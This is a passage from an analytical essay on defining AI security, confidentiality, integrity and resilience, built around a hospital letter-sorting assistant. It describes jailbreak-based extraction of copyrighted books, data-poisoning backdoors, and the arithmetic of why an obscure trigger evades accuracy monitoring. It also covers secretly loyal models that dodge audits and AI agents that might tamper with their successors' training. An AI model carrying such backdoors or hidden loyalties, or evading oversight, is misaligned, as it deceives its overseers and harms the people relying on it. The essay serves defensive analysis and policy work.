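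Villa and colleagues intend the game to cover confidentiality, integrity and availability together. It probably doesn't cover all of availability, because φ receives only a prompt, a context and a result, so its output is the same whether an answer arrives immediately or an hour late. φ also can't account for what an attacker might infer from a thousand individually harmless answers.

Villa and colleagues' most practical result is about systems in which one model proposes an answer and a second accepts or rejects it. They prove that if each model is secure for its own task, the combination is secure for both. An engineer could therefore work on usefulness and harmlessness separately. But the second model must withstand attack too, and they expect it to be about as complex as the first.

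### Leaks through the model's answers

Encrypting the hospital's old referral letters does not protect whatever the assistant's weights have memorized. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization, which is a fact about the weights, from extraction, in which the model reproduces the text. Text that a model reproduces from memory must be in its weights, because "there is nowhere else it could be," as a passage quoted in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) puts it. Anyone allowed to query the model therefore has indirect access to some of the training data, even if disk permissions keep them from opening the original files.

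Books provide the clearest evidence, because researchers can compare a model's output with the printed text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked for the continuation and kept asking for more. They counted only long passages that matched the book almost word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with plain requests and reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 required a jailbreak that repeats a request in many slightly altered forms. Claude reproduced 95.8% of the book after 258 attempts. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts and reproduced 4.0% before stopping at the end of the first chapter.

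These were the best runs for a very famous book. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. They do not rank the four models by overall leakage, because they used different settings for each. The results show that safeguards on commercial models did not reliably stop extraction in 2025. They are weaker evidence about confidential data, because copies and quotations of a bestseller appear all over the internet, while a referral letter may appear in the training data only once.

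Measuring a leak also requires specifying what counts as one. Cooper writes that, by the usual standard, a match must be at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words, to be good evidence of memorization. A shorter match may be a common phrase or text that was in the prompt. Cooper criticizes a rival team that reported coverage of up to 85–90% of a book but counted matches of only five words and drew them from about 100 times as much generated text as the book contains. He accepts that the team's longest matches, of hundreds of words, are genuine.

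A rule against exact copying can be too narrow. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports a passage for which the measured probability of an exact copy was zero, but the probability of a copy within five small edits was about 86%. A system that produces such near-copies satisfies the specification "never reproduce training text exactly", but it could still violate a patient's privacy by reproducing their letter with five small changes.

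Differential privacy can limit these leaks. In its original form, it guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so an attacker learns very little about any one person. But a smaller ε makes a model less accurate, and organizations often choose a large one. Vassilev and colleagues report that the US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release. Taken at face value, that allows a factor of more than 300 million. Actual leakage may be far lower, so they also recommend measuring it with test attacks.

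Villa and colleagues argue that complete confidentiality of training data is incompatible with a useful model. In the privacy game they examine, the attacker knows all the training examples except one and has to guess from the model which of two candidates the developer used for the last one. If no attacker could ever do better than chance, the developer could swap the examples one at a time, without detectable effect, until every picture of a cat had the label "dog". The model would be the same, so it can't have learned to tell cats from dogs. Differential privacy avoids this problem by allowing each example a small effect, and together these effects are enough for the model to learn. The hospital therefore has to decide how much leakage to accept, or keep its most sensitive letters out of the training data.

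### Two official definitions

The European Union's AI Act writes much of the behavioral view into law for high-risk AI systems. Article 15(5) requires these systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Because the requirement covers outputs, it includes attacks that change what a system produces without altering any of its files. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Article 15(4) separately covers errors and faults, which can occur without an attacker.

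The article is narrower than NIST's taxonomy in that it covers only attacks by unauthorized third parties. The doctor is allowed to send letters, but nobody authorized him to change how the assistant ranks them, so he plausibly counts as one. A hospital employee who used the same sentence would be harder to classify that way. Article 15(5) also doesn't define which outputs are correct. Providers must separately declare their systems' accuracy, but average accuracy is weak evidence of how a system behaves under attack.

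The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, defines security more generally. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), the report defines it as being "resilient to technical interference", such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. A crafted letter could count as technical interference, but both examples are closer to a conventional break-in. The report also includes preventing the use of AI for "nefarious purposes" under safety. Jailbreaking a model to get dangerous instructions is therefore an attack under NIST's taxonomy, while the resulting misuse is a safety matter under the report's definitions.

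### Does security depend on intent?

Lin and colleagues want to end this confusion by using intent to separate safety from security. They define a safe AI system as one that avoids causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, data or surroundings, and a secure system as one that withstands intentional attacks and preserves its confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attack involves something of value, a deliberate adversary and a weakness they can exploit.

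They illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. If Alice worries only about noise on the line, a checksum (a short number computed from the message) is enough. If she worries about an eavesdropper, who could replace the checksum along with the message, she needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key shared with Bob. The distinction is useful for planning defenses because Alice has to know in advance which threat she faces to choose the right tool, even though the damaged message might be identical in both cases.

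Separating safety from security by intent works less well for harm that has already occurred. Lin and colleagues say that a hacker who takes over a self-driving car and crashes it causes a security breach and then a safety failure. But the hacker intended the crash, so it's unclear why it counts as a safety failure if safety covers only unintended harm. Qi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by first asking what needs protection. Safety typically protects the outside world from the system, and security protects the system from malicious people. By this test, the hijacking is a security failure and the crash is a safety failure, even though the hacker intended both.

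Qi and colleagues also note that the distinction between adversarial and ordinary use can be unclear. Some people give a system provocative inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as users did with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began producing offensive messages in 2016. These users hardly resemble the malicious hackers and criminal organizations that Lin and colleagues list as adversaries, but their inputs had much the same effect as an attack.

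When a failure is discovered, often nobody knows whether someone caused it deliberately. Suppose the hospital finds that its assistant marks nearly every letter from one clinic as routine. Somebody may have poisoned the training data so that the clinic's letterhead acts as a trigger. Or the clinic may have sent mostly routine cases for years, and the model learned the association from genuine records. The wrong decisions would look the same in both cases, and the weights might be similar too. If the hospital has separate teams for security incidents and malfunctions, it can't tell which should take the case.

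The formula for *R* doesn't depend on whether anyone caused the fault deliberately, because it counts what a stated adversary could do, not what anyone has done. If a clinic's letterhead can make the assistant sort an urgent letter as routine, anyone who can copy the letterhead can cause the same error, so the assistant is insecure against them even if the fault began as an accident. Intent still matters afterwards. Qi and colleagues suggest that under US law a company with no safeguards could be liable for the harm its model does, while a company with good safeguards might escape liability if users deliberately bypassed them. The hospital can start checking the clinic's letters by hand the day it finds the fault, though it may need months to establish whether anyone tampered with its data.

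## Integrity as freedom from covert modification

On another view, integrity depends on whether anyone tampered with the assistant. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could corrupt what a system does. The definition covers the weights, the training data, and the infrastructure for training and running a model. By this definition, an assistant that marks nearly all of one clinic's letters as routine has lost its integrity if somebody planted the association, but not if the assistant learned it from genuine records.

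Banerjee and Aarne's definition of integrity is closer to the U.S. Code's than to the one in NIST's taxonomy of attacks. Their main addition to the conventional meaning is the word "secret". The doctor's odd sentence does not modify the system, so it falls outside their definition.

### Is integrity the neglected property?

Banerjee and Aarne think integrity receives too little attention compared with confidentiality and availability. RAND's report on protecting weights covers confidentiality, and they expect market forces to protect availability. They write that integrity has no equivalent framework that maps the threats, defines security levels and gives concrete guidance. They want NIST to write voluntary standards that add integrity protections to RAND's security levels SL3, SL4 and SL5.

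The gap is real, but "neglected" needs some qualification, because people are working on the problem. ETSI's standard and the EU's AI Act already require measures against data poisoning, and Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) is a research note on that threat alone. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that sabotage of models and their training data had entered the conversation "more and more" as a threat. There is still no agreed scale for how well a developer has protected itself.

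The claim about availability has weaker support. Banerjee and Aarne argue that outages cost a company revenue and customers, but they give no figures. The argument is still reasonable, because customers notice an outage within minutes but may never notice a backdoor, so competition should push companies harder to prevent outages than backdoors.

But lost revenue measures the seller's loss, which can be much smaller than the customer's. Suppose the hospital pays a vendor one cent a letter to run the assistant, and a day's outage costs the vendor $20. If a clerk needs two minutes to sort a letter by hand, the same outage gives the hospital about 67 hours of extra work, and some urgent patients wait longer. A contract with penalties could narrow the gap, if the hospital is a big enough customer to get one. Competition also gives little protection against a rare attack that hits several vendors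 at once, for example because they rent the same data center. Markets probably take care of brief, ordinary outages, but that isn't enough to treat availability as solved for a hospital.

### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide integrity attacks into two types. In model sabotage, the attacker makes a model worse, perhaps less intelligent or more expensive to run. An example is tampering that makes an assistant sort 10% of all letters incorrectly. In model subversion, the attacker gives the model malicious behaviors so that the model itself advances the attacker's interests, for example by moving a particular doctor's patients up the queue.

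Sabotage is the easier type to detect, because developers regularly measure their models' performance. In a companion post, Banerjee adds that some attacks could hurt performance in practice without lowering benchmark scores, and that a visible decline may still be hard to trace to its cause. He cites Stuxnet as a precedent, malware that destroyed Iranian centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. Banerjee and Aarne consider state sabotage of AI models unlikely at current capabilities, but plausible once weapons programs depend on AI.

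They distinguish three grades of subversion:

- **Systematic ideological bias.** The model leans toward one political position on many subjects. Evaluators can find this by asking it about politics repeatedly, although they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be.
- **Basic backdoors.** A trigger sets off the malicious behavior, such as writing insecure code.
- **Sophisticated secret loyalties.** The model works for the attacker across many situations, without a trigger, and uses its own judgment about when to act and how to avoid discovery.

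Banerjee and Aarne regard secret loyalties as the most severe long-term threat, but judged that models at the time of writing lacked the intelligence and situational awareness to scheme in this way. A secret loyalty differs from a basic backdoor mainly in what the model can do, since an attacker might use the same poisoning technique for both. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) have already produced narrower versions, building models that favored one politician under particular conditions and otherwise behaved almost exactly like the originals.

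Banerjee is unsure how dangerous basic backdoors are. A trigger that appears in many places affects many cases, but somebody will probably notice the misbehavior during testing. An obscure trigger is easier to hide but affects fewer cases. An attacker can partly avoid this trade-off by putting an obscure trigger where it will do the most damage.

### A backdoor that accuracy figures miss

The hospital's assistant shows how large the advantage of an obscure trigger can be. Suppose one letter in 10,000 contains the trigger and the backdoor misroutes 94% of those letters. The assistant still sorts 97% of the others correctly. Its overall accuracy is:

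0.9999 × 97% + 0.0001 × 6% = 96.9909%

So accuracy falls from 97% to about 96.99%. At 2,000 letters a day, a letter with the trigger arrives every five days on average, and the backdoor adds roughly one error every five and a half days to the usual 60 a day.

A manager could try to detect the change by collecting more data. Over *n* days, the extra errors grow in proportion to *n*, while the normal variation of seven to eight letters a day grows only with the square root of *n*, so the errors eventually stand out. But they would take about 7,000 days, or 19 years, to reach two standard deviations, even if the manager knew the original accuracy exactly and the mix of letters never changed.

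In the meantime, the assistant would misroute about 69 letters with the trigger each year, compared with about two if it had no backdoor. Anyone who knows the trigger can choose which patients this affects. If one letter in ten contained the trigger, accuracy would fall to about 88%, and the staff would notice on the first day.

The backdoor goes undetected because the manager doesn't know which letters to check. Accuracy is 6% among letters with the trigger phrase, so a handful of them would be enough to expose the problem. Telling her the phrase would therefore cut the statistical work from 19 years to an afternoon. This is a good reason to include secrecy in the definition. Keeping a change secret does additional harm by depriving the people who rely on the system of the chance to test for the change, work around it or switch the system off.

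### Poisoned data before altered weights

Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main route for both sabotage and subversion. An outsider can poison pre-training data by publishing text where developers will collect it, as a security researcher reportedly did with DeepSeek's R1 model. In one experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. But the outsider can't control whether the text gets through the developers' filters or whether later training removes its effect. Poisoning post-training data usually requires an insider, because most of that data is private. An insider can study the filters first, however, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet this data less carefully than text from the internet.

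They rank direct changes to the weights lower because they expect developers to detect them easily. Their examples are setting weights to zero, which is visible in the file, and adding random noise, which makes the model's error jump. Developers routinely save snapshots during training and record the model's error at each one, so they have a baseline for comparison. Banerjee cautions that developers may be moving too fast to make the comparison.

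Both examples are crude, however, and mostly damage a model's performance, so they are weak evidence about a careful alteration that plants one specific behavior. Such an alteration could leave the error on ordinary text almost unchanged, for the same reason that the backdoor barely affects the hospital's accuracy. Banerjee and Aarne partly allow for this by treating model swaps, in which an attacker replaces the genuine weights with a poisoned version trained elsewhere, as a serious exception. They also propose monitoring deployed models, because nobody may ever be certain that a model is clean.

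### Who would do it

Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely attackers, since states have the money, the skills and a record of sabotaging other technologies. Fear of being identified restrains them somewhat. Insiders and terrorist organizations are both moderately likely to attack, but terrorists are less likely to succeed because their limited skills confine them to crude poisoning of public data. Banerjee and Aarne also list AI agents that develop unintended goals and might tamper with the training of their successors, but thought current models probably could not do this. They leave out ordinary criminals, who can make more money from ransomware or stolen data. The rankings are judgments about motive and ability, because there are too few known attacks to estimate likelihood from past cases.

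Within the insider group, Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. In May 2026, Banerjee wrote in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that he was most concerned about the leadership of AI companies and about state actors. A definition that depends only on permission works badly against company leaders, because they are often the ones who grant it.

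### Secret *or* unauthorized

The word "or" makes the definition broad. A modification can be authorized or unauthorized, and open or secret, which gives four combinations.

| | Open | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorized** | The hospital approves a new version of the assistant and tells the clinics what has changed | The chief executive orders engineers to favor letters from a clinic he partly owns, and to tell nobody |
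| **Unauthorized** | An engineer fixes a routing fault at night without the required approval, and emails everyone in the morning | An intruder plants a backdoor |

Because Banerjee and Aarne's definition uses "or", a change that could compromise the system's behavior violates integrity unless it is both authorized and open. If they had written "and", only a change that was both unauthorized and covert, such as an intruder's backdoor, would count.

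The executive's order is the best argument for "or". The engineers used their own logins and followed an instruction from the person in charge, so nothing in the access log looks wrong. Yet patients from other clinics wait longer, and their doctors can't find out why. The law may not help much. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. But to their knowledge, nobody has tested the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, on employees who subvert a model through authorized access.

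The engineer's repair is a harder case. He broke a rule that exists for good reason, since an intruder could also claim to be fixing a fault. But his colleagues know about the change and can check or reverse it the same morning. The hospital can reasonably call both his repair and the executive's order violations of integrity, as long as it doesn't treat them as equally serious.

In February 2025, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok so that it would ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin, quoted in Fortune (2025), said the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation. The change was only partly covert, because xAI had not announced it but had left Grok's prompts open to review. Users found the instruction, and the company reversed the change. However,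 The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump* (2025) pointed out that the prompt also contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this was only meant to keep the prompt from slipping into answers.

In May 2025, xAI blamed another "unauthorized modification" after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, and said that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised stricter checks to stop employees from changing prompts without review. It also promised to publish its prompts so the public could comment on every change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Because publication addresses secrecy rather than authorization, it would also expose a change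 that management had approved, which stricter review by the same management might not.

### Who must approve, and who must know

A definition of "unauthorized" must specify whose authorization counts. The developer is the obvious candidate because it owns the model and employs the people who change it, but if the chief executive alone can give authorization on its behalf, he can authorize his own secret order. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve changes to training data and the release of new models. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends controls on access to the training pipeline that also apply to executives. Under such rules, authorization requires a procedure that no single person can complete, so the executive's secret order would be unauthorized.

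The hospital relies on the base model, but a developer with thousands of customers can't ask each of them to approve every update. The hospital can reasonably expect notice and the chance to keep the old version while it tests the new one. The hospital also changes the model itself through fine-tuning, and those changes affect patients who have no contract with anyone in the supply chain.

A regulator could represent the patients, and might refuse a modification that both the developer and the hospital want. But government approval isn't enough, because Banerjee's list of people who might benefit from a secretly loyal model includes senior officials in the United States and allied countries. The public can't practically approve individual changes to weights, so it can only learn about them and object.

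A few accountable people should therefore approve a change, but many more may need to know about it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* counts a loyalty as secret if it is not disclosed to "operators, auditors, users, or other affected parties". By that standard, telling the hospital's managers about the executive's order would not be enough, because the patients who wait longer are affected parties.

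Disclosure can't mean publishing everything. Banerjee and Aarne themselves want developers to keep their data-filtering algorithms confidential, because an attacker who knows how a filter works can write poisoned text that passes it. A literal reading of "secret" could make any unannounced update to a filter suspect. A more workable rule would be to tell affected people how the system's behavior has changed and whom it favors, and let independent auditors inspect the details. For example, telling people "Letters from this clinic now receive priority, and our chief executive owns part of it" would be enough, but "We have improved the ranking of letters" would not.

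The word "modification" is also a problem because it implies an earlier, legitimate version. Volkswagen, which Banerjee and Aarne cite as a warning about concentrated power, sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The company installed the software at the factory, so comparing a car with the factory version would not have exposed the deception. An AI developer could likewise train a secret loyalty into a model from the start. A definition based on disclosure covers this case without requiring a clean version for comparison.

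Definitions differ on whether behavior that nobody planted can count as a secret loyalty. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's information about its origin. If so, nobody modified the model, and it did not lose integrity in Banerjee and Aarne's sense. The behavior would not be a secret loyalty under the definition in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* either, because that definition requires someone to have caused the behavior intentionally. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the paper that the agenda summarizes, gives a definition in its abstract that has no such requirement. People who relied on Grok's answers had the same reason to want to know about the behavior whether or not someone had planted it.

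Fully disclosing a change lets people challenge it but does not make it fair. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* suggests that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a developer states openly. If the hospital published its chief executive's rule, other clinics could complain and a regulator could forbid it. But until the rule was forbidden, a patient with no other hospital nearby would still have to wait.

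## Resilience as withstanding adverse events and degrading safely

Suppose the hospital follows all three of these views by restricting access to the assistant, testing it against crafted letters, and using a base model from a developer that discloses every change. The server room can still flood, a new kind of crafted letter can get past the tests, and the training data may already have included a poisoned web page. A fourth view is that a definition should allow for some attacks succeeding and some faults occurring. On this view, an AI system is resilient if it keeps doing its most important work when that happens, loses function safely when it has to, and recovers.

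This view suits reversible losses better than permanent ones. An outage ends, and an engineer can restore a damaged file from a backup. But the hospital can't make a stranger forget a patient's letter, and a developer whose weights have been stolen gains little from still having its own copy. A vendor could also use the promise of quick recovery to excuse weak protection. Resilience therefore makes more sense as an addition to prevention than as a replacement for it.

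### Where NIST's wording comes from

Under NIST's AI framework, an AI system is resilient if it can withstand "unexpected adverse events" or unexpected changes in its surroundings or use. It also qualifies if it can keep its functions and structure through internal and external change and, when necessary, "degrade safely and gracefully", which means losing function gradually and safely instead of failing all at once. NIST applies the definition to an AI system's surroundings as well, so the clerks who take over when the hospital's assistant fails are part of what makes it resilient.

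NIST adapted this wording from *Trustworthiness* (ISO/IEC TS 5723, 2022), a vocabulary for information technology in general. There, a resilient system can "maintain its functions and structure" despite change, and "degrade gracefully when this is necessary". *System Resilience*, a wiki page from the German research organization Fraunhofer, quotes a nearly identical sentence from a 2011 ISO standard on supply chains, so the idea was in use in that field long before NIST applied it to AI.

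Among other changes, NIST added "safely" to the definition, so degrading gradually is not enough. A warehouse that ships half its usual parcels after a road closes has degraded gracefully, and everyone can see that parcels are missing. An assistant that sorts letters can also degrade gradually, but as it becomes less accurate, it puts more urgent letters in the routine pile while appearing to work normally.

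NIST also put its own description before the ISO/IEC one, joined by "or". The ISO/IEC version requires a resilient system both to keep its functions and to be able to degrade gracefully, while withstanding unexpected events seems to be enough under NIST's. Suppose the assistant runs on two servers and carries on normally if one fails, but if both fail, letters pile up in an inbox that nobody reads. This system meets NIST's description but not the ISO/IEC definition. The two are therefore not equivalent, though NIST may have meant the "or" only to introduce a restatement.

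### Withstanding trouble or returning to normal

In its next paragraph, NIST describes resilience differently, as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". An assistant that crashes whenever it receives a garbled file and restarts a minute later returns to normal, but it hasn't withstood the file. If an assistant permanently loses half its computing power and from then on handles only urgent letters, it has degraded gracefully but never returns to normal. SEBoK's *System Resilience*, part of an online guide to systems engineering, even lists deorbiting a satellite as an example of graceful degradation.

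The mixture may come from the ISO/IEC vocabulary, which has two definitions of resilience. One, for systems, covers maintaining functions and degrading gracefully. The other, for governance, covers anticipating and adapting to a disruptive event, resisting it, or recovering from it quickly. NIST credits the vocabulary for its first description but gives no source for its second, so the second description's resemblance to the governance definition may be a coincidence.

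The two ideas are compatible if withstanding describes what a system does during the event and recovery describes what happens afterwards. Even then, "normal function" needs to be defined with some care for AI, because a backup may contain the same hidden backdoor as the model it replaces.

NIST's text has a similar problem with security. NIST calls security distinct from resilience but also says it "includes resilience". Both can be true, since a part can be distinct from the whole. But NIST's idea of resilience covers floods as well as attacks. If security includes all of resilience, an assistant that fails in a flood is insecure, even though NIST's definition of "secure" mentions only unauthorized access and use. ISO/IEC avoids the problem by defining security as resistance to intentional, unauthorized acts, which excludes floods.

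Treating security and resilience as overlapping is more coherent. Keeping the service running during an attack on the server involves both. Surviving a flood involves only resilience, while stopping a thief from copying the weights involves only security, because the theft doesn't change how the assistant works.

### When the attacker is already inside

NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (SP 800-160 Volume 2, 2021) is about designing conventional computer systems that can keep working after an attacker gets in. It defines cyber resiliency as the ability to "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to" adverse conditions, stresses, attacks and compromises.

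Each verb stands for a goal. The hospital would anticipate trouble by deciding in advance who sorts the letters if the assistant fails, and withstand it by keeping urgent letters moving to the right doctors. It would recover by restoring the rest of the service, possibly in stages. It would adapt by changing the system or how people use it as threats, technology and working practices change, for example by revising the letter checks after another hospital reports a new trick. The AI framework's definition covers withstanding and recovering, but doesn't explicitly include anticipating or adapting.

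The 2021 guidance and the AI framework differ more in what they assume about attackers. The 2021 guidance assumes that a capable attacker will breach the defenses and stay in the system for a long time. NIST's main concern is the advanced persistent threat, a skilled and well-funded adversary who keeps pursuing the same target and adjusts to its defenses. The AI framework's definition covers adversarial use but does not assume that an attacker is already inside.

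According to NIST, other kinds of resilience engineering typically assume that somebody can detect the disruption. Cyber resiliency doesn't, because an intruder may remain hidden for months or years, so an organization has to be able to withstand an attack it hasn't noticed. The hospital could do this by having a nurse read every letter in the routine pile within two days. This would limit the delay from any misrouting, whether caused by a backdoor, a crafted letter or an ordinary mistake. But at one minute a letter, reading 1,500 routine letters a day would take 25 hours of nursing time, and the assistant would no longer save much work.

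The guidance also puts the organization's mission ahead of any single component. An organization may sacrifice less important parts of a system to contain an attack. The hospital's mission is to get patients to the right doctor in time, and the hospital can do without the assistant if people can take over its work. It should therefore assess the resilience of the whole sorting process, not just the model.

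NIST said in 2021 that whether security includes resilience depends on the definition of security. One NIST definition refers to protective measures that let an organization perform its critical functions despite threats to its systems. Security in this sense overlaps with cyber resiliency but does not cover all of it. A broader definition treats security as freedom from conditions that can cause unacceptable losses of assets. Under that definition, cyber resiliency can be a specialty within security engineering.

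NIST also distinguishes "securely resilient" systems from those that are "resilient otherwise". The first kind stays secure during a disruption, including while it switches between normal and degraded modes. The second keeps running but loses some of its security. For example, if the assistant's server failed and staff moved the letters to a shared mailbox that everyone in the hospital could open, patients would still get appointments but their letters would no longer be confidential. NIST accepts that a system may need to run temporarily in an unsafe or insecure state, depending on the organization's priorities. Many hospitals would probably rather use an open mailbox for an hour than leave urgent letters unread. Security and resilience can therefore conflict, which is another reason not to treat one as part of the other.

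### Reliability, robustness and the EU's rule on faults

Reliability and robustness, two other terms in NIST's framework, are similar to resilience. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". Both definitions come from the same ISO/IEC vocabulary, which took its definition of robustness from an AI terminology standard that said "any circumstances". A system that was robust under any circumstances would never need to degrade, and probably no such system exists.

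*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) uses the example of a new X-ray machine, which can change the format or presentation of the images a model receives. The hospital's assistant would face a similar change if a clinic adopted a new letter template. Suppose the assistant has sorted 97% of letters in the old template correctly for a year, as the hospital requires. It is reliable under those conditions. If it also sorts 97% of the new letters correctly, it is robust to the change. If its accuracy falls to 70%, it is not robust, but the sorting process can still be resilient if staff notice the fall, take over the affected letters and have the model retrained.

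A system can also be robust without being resilient. An assistant might handle fifty different templates but stop completely when it receives an unfamiliar file type, with nobody ready to take over. NIST makes the difference less clear by adding that a robust system should minimize potential harm to people in unexpected settings, which is close to degrading safely.

Resilience also differs from reliability because it includes withstanding deliberate attacks. The stated conditions in a reliability assessment typically don't include an adversary, according to NIST, and they can't include attack methods that nobody has thought of yet. A year of reliable sorting is therefore weak evidence that the assistant will withstand an attack.

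The EU's AI Act requires resilience as part of both robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15(4), on robustness, requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, especially those caused by interaction with people or other systems. It mentions technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. Recital 75, which explains the reasoning behind the requirement, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies occur.

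Nolte and colleagues read Articles 15(4) and 15(5) of the EU's AI Act as dividing threats by intent, so that robustness covers accidents and cybersecurity covers deliberate acts. They call this split artificial because the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act treats both as cyberthreats. Although the two laws use "cybersecurity" differently, Article 42(2) of the AI Act allows a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act to count as evidence of compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

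The EU's text gives more scope for stopping a system than NIST's definition does, since a fail-safe plan may interrupt the system entirely. Stopping works well for a robot arm about to hit someone, but for the assistant it is safe only if a person then reads the letters. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, gives providers more time to work out such plans by postponing the obligations for high-risk systems.

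### Which of two outages is worse?

None of these definitions includes a number. Yacov Haimes's academic definition, which Fraunhofer quotes, refers to withstanding a disruption with "acceptable degradation" and recovering within an acceptable time and at acceptable cost and risk. Anyone who applies such a definition still has to decide what is acceptable and how to measure it.

Suppose an incident cuts system A to 40% of its capacity for 6 hours, after which it recovers steadily over 12 hours. System B stops completely for 2 hours and then returns to full capacity at once. The total loss, in hours of full capacity, is:

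A: (0.6 × 6) + (½ × 0.6 × 12) = 3.6 + 3.6 = 7.2

B: 1 × 2 = 2

System B loses much less in total, but system A never stops working. Other measures also disagree about which is more resilient.

| Measure | System A | System B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest level of service | 40% | 0% | A |
| Total loss, in full-capacity hours | 7.2 | 2 | B |
| Time until full capacity returns | 18 hours | 2 hours | B |
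| Time below 30% of capacity | None | 2 hours | A |
| Time below 50% of capacity | 8 hours | 2 hours | B |

The last two rows differ only in the threshold. If the hospital needs 30% of capacity to handle its urgent letters, system A always has enough. If it needs 50%, system A falls short for the first 6 hours and for another 2 hours while it recovers from 40%.

MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, points out that a resilience metric depends on the chosen events, utility scores, system boundaries and timeframe. Here, the timeframe alone can reverse the result. Over the first 3 hours, system A loses 1.8 full-capacity hours and system B loses 2. Their losses are equal at 3 hours and 20 minutes, and system A's is greater after that. The frequency of incidents also matters, because four stops like system B's would add up to 8 lost full-capacity hours, more than the loss from one slump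 like system A's.

A loss of capacity doesn't always mean a loss of service. If system A can normally sort 5,000 letters a day and the hospital receives 2,000, evenly spread, 40% of capacity is just enough and no letter has to wait. If system B stopped for 2 hours, about 167 letters would arrive in the meantime and have to wait. The hospital should choose its measure before an incident, based on which delays harm patients, because a vendor choosing afterwards could pick the row of the table that looks best.

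### Wrong answers at full capacity

All these measures miss faults that produce wrong answers. Suppose damaged weights raise the share of letters the assistant misroutes from 3% to 30% for 6 hours. About 500 letters arrive in that time, and the assistant sends 150 to the wrong place instead of 15, but it sorts them all on time, so its capacity hasn't fallen. If a manager notices the problem and switches the assistant off, capacity falls to zero and the resilience score gets worse, even though she made the right decision. NIST notes a similar problem in conventional systems, where an attacker's actions may disrupt nothing and the visible disruption may come from defenders removing suspect components.

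Counting correct answers instead of capacity doesn't fully solve this. The faulty assistant still sorts 350 letters correctly, so it scores higher than one that is switched off. But staff know that an unsorted letter needs attention, while a misrouted letter looks as if somebody has already dealt with it. A useful measure has to penalize unsorted and misrouted letters differently.

Let a delayed letter cost 1 unit of harm and a misrouted letter cost *w* units. If the assistant's error rate is *e*, leaving it on costs an average of *e* × *w* per letter. Switching it off costs 1 per letter, assuming that staff eventually sort the delayed letters correctly. The hospital should therefore switch it off when:

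*e* × *w* > 1

If *w* is 10, the loss from leaving the assistant on is 0.3 units per letter on a normal day and 3 during the fault. For the 500 letters, the total loss is 1,500 units if the hospital leaves it on and 500 if the hospital switches it off. The hospital should switch it off whenever the error rate is above 10%. Setting *w* is a medical judgment, and it should be much higher for a letter about chest pain than for one about a routine eye test.

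The manager can apply this rule only if she knows the current error rate. *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model's accuracy on test data doesn't show how it performs under attack or over time. Models also become less accurate as the world changes from what their training data describes, an effect known as concept drift. The paper lists measuring and monitoring resilience, including resilience to unintentional changes, as an area for research.

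NIST's Dioptra testbed is for developing ways to measure how vulnerable AI models are and how well defenses work. Such measurements could help show whether an attack is likely to succeed, but the hospital also needs to know how much harm would follow and how long recovery would take. NIST's *AI Research* page, last updated in August 2026, still describes existing frameworks and guidance as unable to deal comprehensively with several kinds of attack on machine learning.

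### A safe reduced mode for the hospital

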